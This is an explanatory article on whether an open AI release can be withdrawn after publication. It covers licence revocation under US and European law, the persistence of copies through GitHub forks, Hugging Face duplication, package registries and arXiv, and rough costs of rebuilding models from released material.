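# Can an open AI release be taken back? Licences, copies and training data after publication

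## What does an AI developer release, and what would taking it back mean?

Suppose a small team designs a new architecture for language models and publishes the code and a written description on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, under the Apache 2.0 licence. For two months, strangers read the material, download it and try it out. Then the team changes its mind and wants all of it gone.

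An open AI release makes code, a description of an architecture or a trained model publicly downloadable. Universities, non-profit institutes, start-ups and very large companies all make such releases, some for the sake of open science and others to win customers. Arcee AI, a little-known start-up, bet much of its remaining cash on a 33-day training run for a model that anyone can download, according to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment written with guidance from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a scale of openness that runs from models that outsiders cannot access to releases with every component free for any use. How much of a release a developer can undo depends on where the release falls on that scale and on what "undo" means.

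### Repositories, commits and licences

A repository is a project folder stored with its history. Each time a developer saves a set of changes, the version-control program (nearly always Git) records a commit, which is a snapshot of the files with an author, a date, a short message and a unique identifier. Deleting a file in the ordinary way adds another commit but leaves the old version in the history, and a person who copies the repository normally gets the history too.

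Code is under copyright from the moment someone writes it, so other people need permission to copy, change or distribute it. An open licence is a standard text, usually a file in the repository, in which the copyright holder gives everyone that permission in advance. Apache 2.0 and MIT are permissive licences, which allow nearly any use, including in a competing product, as long as the user keeps the copyright and licence notices. A copyleft licence such as the GPL also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to do so on the same terms. Many downloadable models come with neither kind of licence. Meta attaches restrictive conditions to its Llama models, which is one reason Bengio and colleagues do not count them as open source.

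### How a language model learns

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Its architecture specifies which layers the formula has, their order, and what each layer computes. The weights are random until training sets them, and before then the model produces gibberish.

A model learns from a training corpus, a collection of text and code. Developers gather it from web pages, scientific papers, public code repositories and other sources, then remove duplicates and material they consider poor or harmful. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one such effort in unusual detail. It comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes nearly everything it makes. After cleaning, Ai2 had a pool of 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the main stage of training.

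The main stage of training is pretraining. The model predicts each next token in the corpus, and after every batch the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Olmo 3 processed up to 5.9 trillion tokens this way. The team then trained it on another 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and finally on long documents.

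Every corpus stops somewhere, and the day on which it stops is the model's cutoff date. Nothing that appeared later can have shaped the weights until the developer trains again on newer material. (A model with web access can still look newer things up, but then it is reading them afresh each time.)

After pretraining, developers train the model on worked examples and on pairs of better and worse answers, then on exercises that a program can mark, such as mathematics problems and code with tests. For the larger Olmo 3 model, pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 days and this further training took about 9, on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic.

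People download the team's repository, and if it is public when someone is collecting training data, it may also end up in a training corpus, as a few thousand tokens among trillions.

### What a stranger can do with each part

A stranger may be able to read what a developer has released, run it, or rebuild the model from it. Reading is free, while the cost of running or rebuilding is mostly GPU rent. Nebius, which rents out GPUs, has charged $4.50 an hour for Nvidia's older H100 and $9.50 for the newer B300 since October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Customers who accept that Nebius may take the machine back at any moment pay a spot price, which averaged $1.34 for the H100 and $6.03 for the B300 over the thirty days to 6 December, according to *Nebius Aktie unter Druck* (2026).

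A written description of an architecture is the smallest thing a developer can publish. Nobody can run it until someone turns it into code. It can be very short. *Introducing Olmicro*, Ai2's November 2026 announcement of five small models, states in one sentence that four fifths of the layers use Gated DeltaNet and one fifth use full attention. Gated DeltaNet layers are recurrent, which means they carry a running summary of the text forward, while full attention layers compare each token with all the earlier ones. That sentence gives an engineer the main idea, but not the exact dimensions and settings.

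Testing an idea of this sort is also cheap. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, reports the GPU time used to train models with a similar hybrid design. A model with 100 million weights took 2.6 GPU-hours and one with a billion took 272, which would cost about $12 and $1,200 at the hourly list price of an H100.

A good description also saves an outsider from repeating the work that led to it. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports about 1.49 million GPU-hours for the final training runs of the Olmo 3 family, and about 13.2 million for the whole project, including development and the generation of artificial training data. Those hours come from different kinds of chips, so the ratio is rough. Still, most of the computing went into work other than the final runs, and an outsider who follows the published recipe and downloads the published data does not need to repeat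 that work.

Source code goes further than a description, because a stranger can run and change it as well as read it. Inference code loads finished weights and produces answers, and it is the only kind Meta supplies with Llama. Training code makes new weights. Code for the whole process can be short. The researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project covers training, inference and a chat page in around 8,000 lines (Willison, *nanochat*). By January 2026, according to a progress report quoted by Willison (2026), it could produce a model slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-2 in 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73. OpenAI's own training run in 2019 had cost about $43,000.

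Weights, by contrast, tell a reader almost nothing, since they are billions of bare numbers, but anyone with enough memory can run them right away and train them further on new material (fine-tuning). The memory needed varies widely. Willison has run a model with 27 billion weights on a laptop. Inkling, which the start-up Thinking Machines Lab published under Apache 2.0 in July 2026, has 975 billion weights and needs about eight B300 GPUs, or half as many in a compressed version, according to a report from The Register that SoylentNews (2026) reposted. Renting eight B300s costs $76 an hour at list price. The weights alone are not enough to remake the model from the beginning. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that this takes the training code and the data, and that most "open" releases leave out at least one of them.

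Finally, people can read, search and train on released training data. Ai2 published the Olmo 3 corpus together with the code, the weights, the training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. With these, an outsider can rebuild the model, or go back to any checkpoint and continue training differently from there. The release also includes a sample of 150 billion tokens for people with smaller budgets. The Olmicro release is just as complete and has 1,707 checkpoints.

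Multiplying published training times by the Nebius prices gives a rough bill for rebuilding:

| What the stranger trains | GPU-hours | At spot price | At list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-level model from the nanochat code | 24 (H100) | $33 | $110 |
| One-billion-weight test of a hybrid architecture | 272 (GH200, priced as H100) | $360 | $1,200 |
| Smallest Olmicro, 275 million weights (pretraining only) | 190 (B300) | $1,200 | $1,800 |
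| Largest Olmicro, 2.7 billion weights | 21,500 (B300) | $130,000 | $200,000 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion weights | 1.38 million (H100) | $1.8 million | $6.2 million |

The spot figure in the last row is optimistic, since nobody can count on keeping 1,024 interruptible machines for eight weeks. Ettinger and colleagues assume $2 an hour and arrive at $2.75 million. *EngGPT2* (2026) falls between the two largest models in the table, with 250,000 GPU-hours and an estimated €500,000 for its full training. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. For an architecture from a small team, though, the cheap rows are the relevant ones, and a graduate student could test it in a weekend.

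### Three things "taking it back" can mean

A developer that wants to take back a release may mean that nobody should be allowed to use it, have a copy of it, or know what it contains. People tend to confuse these goals, but a developer can achieve one without making progress on the others.

Revocation is the legal act of cancelling the permission. If it worked, a company that kept using the team's code would be infringing copyright, but the code would still be on the company's servers and would run as well as before. Models can also be used in ways the developer never permitted. Özcan and colleagues mention the allegation that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work although the licence forbade it. After an accidental leak, the files circulate even though there is no permission to cancel.

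A team can withdraw a release by deleting its own public copy, which takes a minute. Removing the other copies depends on hosting sites, users who copied the repository to another account, and anyone who downloaded the files. Bengio and colleagues call the release of weights "irreversible", because no one can recall all the existing copies once the weights are public. Hosts such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model off their own sites, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can still get it if somebody has saved it or put it up elsewhere.

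Removing the knowledge would mean making people who read the description forget the idea, and making models trained on the code behave as if it had never been in their training data. It is impossible to make people forget on demand. Removing the knowledge from a model is at least a technical question, but there is no file to delete, because what the model learned from the repository is spread over the same weights as everything else it learned.

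Which of these matters most depends on what was released. No one can memorise 975 billion numbers, so taking back weights depends almost entirely on the copies. But some of a model's value can spread without a copy of its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one, and Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who needed as few as 1,000 such examples to fine-tune a highly capable model. Deleting every copy of the stronger model's weights would not change the new model.

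An architecture is close to the opposite. If its main idea fits in a sentence, a developer could in principle recover every copy of the repository and still have taken back very little, because a reader who remembers the sentence can write new code and test it for the price of a laptop. Source code lies in between. Its exact text is easy to copy but hard to remember, though someone who remembers what the program does can write it again with some work.

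It would therefore help the team to ask why it wants the release gone. If a competitor is selling a product that contains the code, the problem is permission. If an old commit contains a password or a customer's data, the problem is copies, and it is urgent. If the team now thinks the idea itself is dangerous or very valuable, it wants the knowledge back, but strangers have already been reading it for two months.

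## Can an open licence be revoked?

The team released its architecture under Apache 2.0, so it cannot revoke the permission. Under the licence, reproduced in full in SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* (2004), each contributor grants everyone a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence. Anyone who keeps the notices may go on copying, changing and selling the code, whatever the team announces later. The answer might be less certain under a different licence, because some widely used licences contain nothing about revocation.

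### What the licence texts contain

The MIT licence is only a few sentences long. It has no term on how long the permission lasts and, as Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues note in *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (2024), none on revocation.

The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License v2.0 only* (1991) does not contain the word "irrevocable", but two of its sections give users some of the same protection. Section 4 ends the licence of anyone who breaks the terms, but people who received copies from that person keep their own licences as long as they comply. Under section 6, everyone who receives a copy gets a licence directly from the original licensor. The foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (2007) explicitly grants rights that last for the term of copyright and are irrevocable as long as the user meets the conditions.

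| Licence | How long the permission lasts | Revocation by the licensor | What ends the permission for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | No term | No term | No term |
| Apache 2.0 | Perpetual | Irrevocable | The patent permission ends if the user sues anyone for patent infringement over the code |
| GPLv2 | No term | No direct term; recipients who comply keep their licences | Any breach, automatically |
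| GPLv3 | The term of copyright | Irrevocable if the user meets the conditions | A breach, after a period in which the user can put it right |

The last column covers termination for breach, which differs from revocation because the user has broken the licence's terms. A company that sells a device containing GPLv2 software and refuses to supply the source code loses its licence. In 2004 a Munich court upheld an injunction on this basis against Sitecom, a maker of network equipment. A developer can stop a company that breaches the terms, but everyone who complies with them keeps their licence, including that company's customers.

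### When the text leaves revocation open

By default, a licence in US law is "revocable at will", so whoever gave the permission can take it back at any time, as the lawyer Mitchell explains in *Two Kinds of “Relicensing”*. For example, a landowner who lets the neighbours walk across a field can later change their mind. Lawyers call this kind of one-sided permission a bare licence. If the MIT licence were a bare licence, a developer could cancel it with an announcement, at least for the people who heard it.

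Mitchell doubts that it works this way. Open licences are nearly always granted through contracts, and someone who gives permission in a contract cannot withdraw it unless the other side breaks the contract. A contract needs consideration, meaning that each side gives something for what it gets. Lawyers generally read *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 US appeals court decision about model-railway software, as holding that a developer receives consideration under an open licence even when the user downloads the code for free.

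This precedent has a gap. In an analysis published by Software Freedom Conservancy (2018), a non-profit that supports free software projects, the lawyer Pamela Chestek points out that the developer in that case argued that there was consideration, whereas a developer who wanted to escape a licence would argue that there was none. Chestek knew of no other decision that examined the question in depth. Under a California precedent from 1937, a party can also end a contract that has no fixed duration by giving reasonable notice, although the same decision allows an indefinite term if it depends on how the parties behave. A licence that lasts as long as the user complies arguably has such a term.

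Even if the contract argument fails, the developer will probably face promissory estoppel, a rule that lets courts enforce promises others have relied on. The details vary from state to state. Chestek's version of the test requires a clear promise, made by someone who had reason to expect that others would act on it. Those others must have acted on it and must face a harm that only enforcing the promise can prevent. Chestek considers this easy to show for widely used software such as Linux, since many businesses could hardly operate without it.

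Reliance is harder to show for a small AI release. A start-up that has spent two months building a product on someone's MIT-licensed code has a decent claim. A student who downloaded the same code and forgot about it has hardly relied on it, so a revocation might well work against the student. But the developer had little to fear from that student even before revoking the licence.

Revoking a licence also requires telling its users. In *License Review Submission*, a discussion on the mailing list where the Open Source Initiative (OSI) reviews new licences, Chestek (2025) took the view that the standard MIT licence is terminable because its text does not make it irrevocable. But the developer would have to tell each user that the licence was over and prove that the user knew, Chestek wrote. A notice in the repository would not be enough, because someone may have downloaded the code once and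 never returned. Someone who first finds a copy in 2030 with the MIT text still attached would also have good reason to believe it, and Mitchell thinks it is probably impossible to track down every such copy.

The dispute over GPLv2 is about how far its text binds the developer. It arose in 2018, when a few people suggested that programmers who rejected Linux's new code of conduct might disrupt its licensing. Chestek's analysis responded to that worry, according to Software Freedom Conservancy's *Conservancy Adds Expanded Section To Copyleft Guide On GPLv2 Irrevocability* (2018). Chestek reads sections 4, 5 and 6 together as an irrevocable licence from every contributor. An anonymous poster on the Linux kernel mailing list, clarityabovecompulsion (2018), objected that section 4 restricts only licensees, whom the text addresses as "you", not the person who grants the licence.

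The objection has some force for an author who wrote a whole program alone. Chestek's argument depends on contributors accepting the licence themselves when they modify an existing program. This applies to people who add code to Linux, but not to a team that publishes only its own code. Users of that team's code would have to rely more on estoppel.

Specialists disagree about whether even the short MIT licence can be revoked. Chestek calls it terminable, while Mitchell thinks that revoking it is hard or practically impossible. Bradley Kühn of the Conservancy calls it irrevocable in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* (2026). None of them cites a case in which a court decided whether a developer could revoke an open licence from users who had kept to its terms. Mitchell wonders whether a big company will one day use its legal budget to try to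 revoke a competitor's licence, if only to force a delay.

All of this is US law, as the computer scientist Zacchiroli (2018) remarked when the Conservancy published its analysis. Some European countries, by contrast, give authors a personal right to withdraw a published work. In France an author can do so after compensating the licensee, but article L121-7 of the Intellectual Property Code denies this right to software authors unless their contract grants it.

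German law has no such express exclusion. Section 42 of the German Copyright Act lets authors recall a licence if the work no longer reflects their convictions and they cannot reasonably be expected to let its use continue. They cannot waive this right in advance. An engineer who had come to think an architecture dangerous might try to use this right. But authors who recall a work must compensate the licence holders, who would here be an unknown number of strangers. It is also uncertain whether a German court would apply the rule to code under an open licence.

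### New terms for new versions

When a company announces that it has "relicensed" a project, it usually hasn't revoked the earlier licence. Mitchell's examples include MongoDB, Elastic, Redis and HashiCorp, which put new terms on future work. Earlier versions stayed available under the earlier licence, and anyone could continue development from them. A copyright holder can also offer an old version under a new licence, but users can then choose either licence. Many GPLv2 projects did this when GPLv3 came out.

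Relicensing can still be valuable. Álvaro Trigo published fullpage.js, a library for building websites, under MIT, later moved it to the GPL, and charges customers who do not want to meet the GPL's conditions. In *Switching Open Software Terms*, Mitchell saw no legal problem with this. The old versions remain under MIT, and copies that don't mention the change may turn up for years. But the old versions accumulate bugs, security holes and compatibility problems, so over time more users want the new version and have to accept its terms.

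Changing a project's licence is more complicated when the project includes work by outside contributors. The owner of a permissively licensed project can put new terms on new work but must keep the contributors' notices. In a copyleft project, the owner needs rights to all the contributions before moving to terms that the old licence does not allow.

The team in our example would gain little from relicensing, because it published a finished idea and the October version contains nearly everything a competitor would want.

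### The exception after 35 years

In the United States, 17 U.S.C. § 203 lets authors terminate even an "irrevocable" licence if they granted it in 1978 or later, and no agreement to the contrary can prevent this.

If a researcher working alone publishes code under Apache 2.0 in December 2026, the window for termination opens 35 years later, in December 2061, and closes in December 2066. If a grant covers the right of publication, the window opens 35 years after publication or 40 years after the grant, whichever comes first. The dates are the same under either rule if the researcher grants the licence and publishes the code on the same day.

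The researcher has to choose a termination date inside the window and serve a signed, written notice on the licensee two to ten years before that date. The notice could go out between December 2051 and December 2064. The researcher must also record a copy with the Copyright Office before the termination takes effect. Nobody could serve a notice under this section before 1 January 2003, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Termination of Transfers and Licenses Under 17 U.S.C. §203*. Open licences are only now getting old enough to be terminated this way. For code that an individual released when GPLv2 appeared in June 1991, the window opened in June 2026.

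The section doesn't cover most AI releases, because it excludes works made for hire, such as code that employees write as part of their jobs. When several authors have licensed a joint work, a majority of them must agree to terminate the licence. After termination, users may keep using derivative works they have already made, under the old terms, but may not make new ones. The section affects only rights under the US copyright statute, so a user in Berlin could keep relying on the licence.

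It is also unclear how anyone would serve a notice on the general public. Someone answering a question on Law Stack Exchange in 2021 raised this problem and found no reports of anyone trying to end an open licence in this way. A forum answer is weak evidence, but the delay alone makes the exception almost useless to AI developers, because an architecture from 2026 is unlikely to be worth recalling in 2061.

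### What no licence controls

A copyright licence covers only what copyright protects. Copyright protects expression, such as a program's code or the wording of a description, but not the method that the code carries out or the description explains. The US Copyright Act excludes ideas, processes and methods of operation, and the EU's Software Directive excludes the ideas and principles behind a program.

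Someone who reads the team's description and writes new code for the same arrangement of layers has copied nothing that copyright protects. To avoid copying the original code by accident, programmers can do a clean-room rewrite, in which some people study the original and write down what it does, and others who have never seen the code write a new program from those notes. People would remain free to do this even if the team could revoke its licence.

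Other areas of law do cover methods. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, lists patents, which sometimes cover AI algorithms and architectures, and trade secrets, which protect confidential information. US and EU law protect a trade secret only if it is actually secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it that way. Publishing the secret on GitHub under an open licence ends that protection, and deleting the repository after strangers have read it does not restore the protection. If a secret leaks, its owner may still be able to sue a person who stole it or broke a duty of confidence, but a team that published on purpose has no such person to sue.

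Patents are available only for new inventions, and the team's own release counts as prior art, the earlier public knowledge against which a patent office judges novelty. In the United States, inventors have a year after their own disclosure to apply, so if the team published on 1 October 2026, it can file there until 1 October 2027. Europe has no general grace period. The European Patent Convention makes exceptions only for disclosures resulting from an evident abuse and displays at certain international exhibitions, so the team lost its chance of a European patent on the day of the release. The release also prevents competitors from patenting the idea afterwards, which some developers want.

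A US patent would not help the team against people who use its code, because under Apache 2.0 each contributor gives users a patent licence for the contribution. Users lose that licence only if they start patent litigation over the code. The patent might work against someone who had written a separate implementation, because the licence covers the released work and not the general idea.

It is unsettled whether copyright covers a trained model's weights at all. Copyright protects human creative work, and although people choose the architecture, the data and the settings, a program computes the weights. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, and Peter Henderson, a professor at Princeton, argue that the restrictive terms OpenAI, Google and Meta attach to their models have an uncertain legal basis, according to PPC Land's *Legal experts warn AI terms of service may prove unenforceable in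 court*.

If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, people who have a copy do not need a copyright licence to use it, so they lose nothing if the developer revokes the licence. The developer could still try to sue for breach of contract. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who downloaded the weights from a mirror (a public copy on another site) may never have done so.

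### Should developers be able to revoke?

Gagnon and colleagues think that developers should be able to reserve a right to revoke the licence when they release a model, because some problems appear only after release. The model may turn out to be biased, its safeguards may be easy to bypass, or people may use it in harmful ways that nobody foresaw. New laws may also make the developer liable for some of this. They mention WizardLM 2, which Microsoft published under an Apache licence and soon deleted because it had not gone through toxicity testing. By then other people had downloaded and reshared it, and Microsoft could not retract the licence.

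One paper proposes a family of "modifiable" licences, such as M-MIT and M-Apache. These would let the developer require all users to update to a new version, accept new limits on use or stop using the model. In return, the developer would have to act in good faith, treat all users alike and give them time to adapt. The paper gives the example of a model that analyses body movement to prevent accidents at work. If the developer learned that someone was using it for mass surveillance, the developer could ban that use for everyone and give users 30 days to comply. Wanting to charge for the model or take it away from a competitor would not be a valid reason to change the terms.

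The draft clauses at the end of the paper are looser than this description. They give users no time to adapt, and one of the valid reasons for revocation is to "prevent liability to the licensor". A user could follow every rule and still lose the right to use the model because someone else had threatened to sue the developer.

Gagnon and colleagues accept that some users will avoid software they might lose. They think companies can manage the risk, since many already design their products to work with more than one language model. They also concede that replacing a model takes a lot of testing, and that git has no "kill switch", because copies send no information back to the original repository. A company with a legal department would probably notice a revocation and obey it, but someone running a surveillance system on a private copy could ignore it. A developer also has to choose a modifiable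 licence at release, so the idea comes too late for a team that has already used Apache 2.0.

In July 2025 the developer Jean-Sebastien Carle asked the Open Source Initiative (OSI) for an "Irrevocable MIT License". Carle complained that people had built products on popular packages that later switched to paid licences. The draft barred copyright holders from revoking, changing or relicensing released versions, or removing them from public repositories just to limit access.

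The lawyers who replied did not object to irrevocability but disliked the draft. Smith (2025), in *License Review Submission*, pointed out that Apache 2.0 is already irrevocable, and that a ban on the copyright holder modifying the software would violate the OSI's own definition of open source. Chestek thought that adding the words "perpetual" and "irrevocable" to the MIT grant would be enough, and asked whether anyone was really trying to revoke MIT licences. Chestek was more concerned about the rule against removal, since a developer may need to take code down for security reasons and should not have to maintain a copy forever. Landley (2025), a programmer in the same discussion, answered that estoppel already protects old permissions and that other people can host the old code.

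Carle's complaint was mostly about new versions, and an irrevocable licence for version 1 does not oblige anyone to give away version 2. Still, people who build on free code need to know that the permission will last. The Free Software Foundation does not consider software free if the developer can revoke the licence when the user has done nothing wrong. In its GPL FAQ, quoted in a post in Debian's *Can a recipients rights under GNU GPL be revoked?* (2019), the foundation says that the public's right to use a GPL program "cannot be withdrawn".

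Gagnon and colleagues observe that the OSI's definition does not mention irrevocability. But it does forbid discrimination against fields of endeavour, so a licence the developer can change would conflict with the definition once the developer banned a particular use, if not before.

Some model licences already contain milder clauses of this kind. Responsible AI licences, or RAILs, list forbidden uses, and anyone who passes the model on must include the same restrictions in their own terms. The RAIL released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 also asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model, and reserves a right to restrict, remotely if possible, any use that violates the licence. The developer has no means of doing this when the weights are on someone's own computer. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL M Unclear*, wondered how far the drafters of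 such a licence were trying to act against unethical uses and how far they were expressing concern.

Meta can terminate its Llama licence only for users who breach it, and they must then delete the model. The licence's other restrictions keep Llama from counting as open source, and critics call presenting such releases as open "openwashing", according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025).

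California has gone further by requiring providers to revoke a licence in some cases. Its AI Transparency Act requires providers of generative AI to put hidden labels in the images, video and audio their systems make. A provider who licenses a system must require by contract that the licensee keep the labelling function, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The National Law Review reports that, from 2 August 2026, a provider who knew a licensee was leaving out the required labels had to revoke the licence within 96 hours.

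A draft amendment, SB 1000, shortened this to 72 hours and also required the licensee to stop using modified copies. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs objected that developers can build on open code only because the licences are irrevocable. Kühn replied, correctly, that a provider can publish a model under MIT with an extra term that allows termination, but users would then no longer have the plain MIT permission the companies wanted to preserve. The Build's *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now* found the clause less alarming than its critics did. The clause applied only when a provider learned that an identifiable licensee had modified the system so that it no longer complied, and people who download open weights are often anonymous.

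The governor signed SB 1000 on 30 September 2026, and it took effect immediately. The amendment removed a threshold of a million monthly users, so the act now covers small providers too, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). The article describes the signed act's labelling duties but does not mention licence termination. The labels go into images, video and audio, so a team whose model produces only text has nothing to label.

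## Does deleting a repository or model remove the copies?

Deleting the repository removes only the team's own public copy. Suppose that since October three strangers have forked the repository (copied it to their own GitHub accounts) and fifty more have cloned it (downloaded the files and their history to their own machines). Those 53 copies remain after the deletion. The team can look up the public forks beforehand, but it has no list of who cloned the repository.

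### What stays on GitHub

Neither the team nor GitHub can remove anything from other people's clones. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* tells owners that they can only send those people instructions and hope they comply.

Deleting a public repository leaves its forks online. An active public fork becomes the new "upstream" repository, the parent of all the others, according to GitHub's *Forks*, part of the current documentation for the edition that companies run on their own servers. GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility?*, which covers an edition that GitHub discontinued in June 2026, specifies the oldest active fork. If a student forked the project in its first week, visitors can still clone the student's copy after the team deletes the original.

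Some commits can also survive deletion even though nobody copied them on purpose, because GitHub stores a repository and its forks as one network with shared data. Leon demonstrated this in *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub*, a 2024 blog post for the company Truffle Security. Leon created a repository, had it forked, added a commit that the fork never picked up, and then deleted the repository. The commit was still readable through the fork. Leon also forked a repository, added a commit to the fork, deleted the fork, and could still open the commit through the original.

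No page links to such a commit any more, so a person needs its identifier, called a hash, to open it. GitHub accepts a shortened hash of at least four characters, as long as no other commit starts with the same characters. Each character has 16 possible values, so a script can try all 16^4 = 65,536 four-character combinations. Busier repositories need longer prefixes. The example in Leon's post has six characters, which allows about 16.8 million combinations. An easier way is to search for the hashes of deleted commits in an outside archive that has been saving GitHub's public events for a decade.

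Leon looked at three often-forked repositories belonging to a large AI company and found 40 working API keys (passwords that programs use to access a service) in deleted forks. Another big technology company accidentally published a key to an employee's account, which had wide access to the company's code. The company immediately deleted the repository containing it, but Leon could still read the key through a fork.

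GitHub did not dispute any of this, and told the trade publication TechTarget that it was "expected and documented behavior" (*Researcher says deleted GitHub data can be accessed 'forever'*). GitHub's documentation still warns that commits can remain accessible in the network after someone deletes a fork. Leon accepted that GitHub had been open about the design but thought most users would never understand it, since they reasonably take "delete" to mean the data is gone.

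The surviving commits matter less to the team than the three forks, which already contain the architecture. The commits would matter more if the team had added something valuable in November, such as much better training settings, and none of the forks had been updated since.

Making the repository private instead of deleting it would keep the project's history and discussions for the team, but it wouldn't remove the copies either. The public forks split into a separate network and stay public, even if the team later deletes the private repository. The project also permanently loses the stars (bookmarks that show its popularity) of everyone who no longer has access.

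Making a private repository public can also expose code from its private forks. Many teams develop a tool in a private repository, keep a private fork for features they don't want to release, and then publish the original. According to Leon, anyone can then read the commits that the team made in the private fork before it published the original. GitHub confirms that these commits move into the public network.

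To remove one file, such as a list of customers, a developer can rewrite the repository's history with a tool called git-filter-repo and upload the cleaned version. GitHub will not purge the old commit from its storage while any branch, tag, pull request or fork still refers to it. A colleague with an old clone can also restore the file by accident with two ordinary commands. Rewriting changes the hashes of all later commits, so a stranger with an old clone can compare the two histories and quickly find what the developer removed. If the sensitive data is a password, GitHub advises changing it first, which may be all the developer needs to do.

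### Models on Hugging Face

Many developers publish weights on Hugging Face, where the owner can delete a model's repository but, as Hugging Face warns, cannot undo the deletion.

Copying a model on Hugging Face is even easier than copying a repository on GitHub. Each model page has a "Duplicate this model" option, and Hugging Face's *Next Steps* says that duplication is nearly instant because the site recognises data it already stores. A stranger can therefore copy hundreds of gigabytes of weights to another account without downloading them. If the stranger makes the duplicate private, the developer will probably never learn that it exists.

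Developers can turn off Hugging Face's duplication button, and it does not work for gated models, which users must request access to. But anyone who can download the weights can still upload them again under another name, and Hugging Face's documentation gives the commands for doing so.

A developer can also make a release harder to withdraw by requesting a DOI, a permanent identifier that researchers use in citations. Hugging Face intends models with a DOI to stay up indefinitely, and the owner has to ask its support staff to delete one, according to Hugging Face's *Introducing DOI* (2022).

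### Packages and papers

Developers often also publish code as a package, which other programmers can install with one command from a site called a registry. The main registries include PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript, crates.io for Rust and Maven Central for Java. Software that depends on a package typically fetches it from the registry automatically, so deleting a package can break programs whose authors have never heard of it.

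In 2016, after a dispute about a package's name, a developer deleted everything he had published on npm, including left-pad, a package of about a dozen lines. Thousands of projects used left-pad, and builds failed across the web (Denbraver, 2025, *Package deletion policies*). npm then republished the package against its author's wishes.

Most package registries now restrict deletion. *PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024) compared 13 registries and found only four that let owners delete freely. npm and crates.io let owners delete a package fairly easily for three days, and after that only if hardly anyone uses it. Crates.io used to forbid owners to delete anything, but had introduced its current rules by February 2025, when Bieniek (2025) described them in *crates.io*.

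PyPI is one of the four exceptions, and the most important one for AI because so much AI code is written in Python. In June 2024 the developers of PySimpleGUI, a tool for building windows and buttons, changed its licence and deleted nearly all the earlier releases, which people had been downloading about 25,000 times a day. Woodruff and Challande wanted to limit deletion to the first 72 hours after upload, partly because of such cases and partly because people who upload malware can delete it to hide the evidence.

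A proposal to limit deletion on PyPI rejected npm's approach, which blocks the deletion of a package when other packages depend on it. Under that rule, any stranger can stop a developer from deleting a package by publishing another that depends on it. Someone on npm has already published a package called "everything" that depended on every other public package. The proposal was withdrawn in September 2025, without a decision on its merits, because the process it used is meant for changes to Python's standards and was not necessarily the right place to set PyPI's policies. PyPI could still adopt such a limit.

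Registries that restrict deletion usually offer a milder step called yanking. Installers skip a yanked version unless a user asks for exactly that version, as PyPI's *Yanking* explains. When a release is broken, yanking gives new users a working version without disrupting existing projects, but it is not meant to stop anyone from getting the code. Rust's *cargo yank* notes that people can still download the yanked version directly, and that projects can still use it if they have recorded it in a lock file, a list of the exact versions they use.

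Some services do not let the author delete anything. When someone first requests a package written in Go, Google's mirror normally saves a copy, which may stay available after the developer deletes the original repository. The developer can "retract" a version, which hides it from the usual tools. However, if the mirror's software cannot detect a suitable licence, it keeps only a temporary copy, according to Go's documentation. An open licence like the team's therefore helps the copy survive.

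Maven Central does not remove or change published components at their authors' request. Sonatype's *Immutability of Published Components* says this lets developers rebuild a program from exactly the same parts. Sonatype's *Can I change, modify, delete, remove, or update a component on Central?* explains that deletion would not reach every copy, because the usual Java tools download a version once and then reuse the local file. Mirrors cause a similar problem for npm, whose older post *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!* counted several thousand copies of the registry and called published data "irreversibly public".

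If the team also described its architecture in a paper on arXiv, where most AI researchers post their work, it can't delete the paper once arXiv has announced it. The team can still withdraw the paper, which adds a new version with a public explanation and no text, but readers can open the earlier versions, according to arXiv's help page *Withdrawing an article*. arXiv keeps those versions because it treats each public version as a permanent part of the scientific record, according to another page, *Submission Version Availability*. Withdrawal can even attract readers, such as Rao, Young and colleagues (2024), who collected over 14,000 withdrawn arXiv papers, with their authors' explanations, into a dataset for research on retractions.

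Zenodo, a repository for research data and software, lets owners delete a record themselves in the first 30 days, according to its help page *Can I delete my record after publishing?* (2026). After that, they have to give Zenodo's staff a reason. Either way, a "tombstone" page stays behind so that links in citations still work, as OpenAIRE's *Zenodo Introduces a New Way to Manage and Correct Published Records* (2025) explains.

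The table also includes two archives, Software Heritage and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which collect public material even if its author does not submit it.

| Channel | What the owner can delete, and when | What the owner can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | The repository, at any time | Make it private |
| Hugging Face | The repository, at any time; with a DOI, only through support | Make it private |
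| PyPI | Any file, release or project, at any time | Yank a release |
| npm | Within 72 hours if no other package depends on it; later only if it also has a single owner and had under 300 downloads in the past week | Deprecate it, so that users see a warning |
| crates.io | Within 72 hours; later only if it has a single owner, under 500 downloads for each month since publication, and no other package depends on it | Yank a version |
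| Go module mirror | Nothing | Retract a version |
| Maven Central | Nothing | Publish a corrected version |
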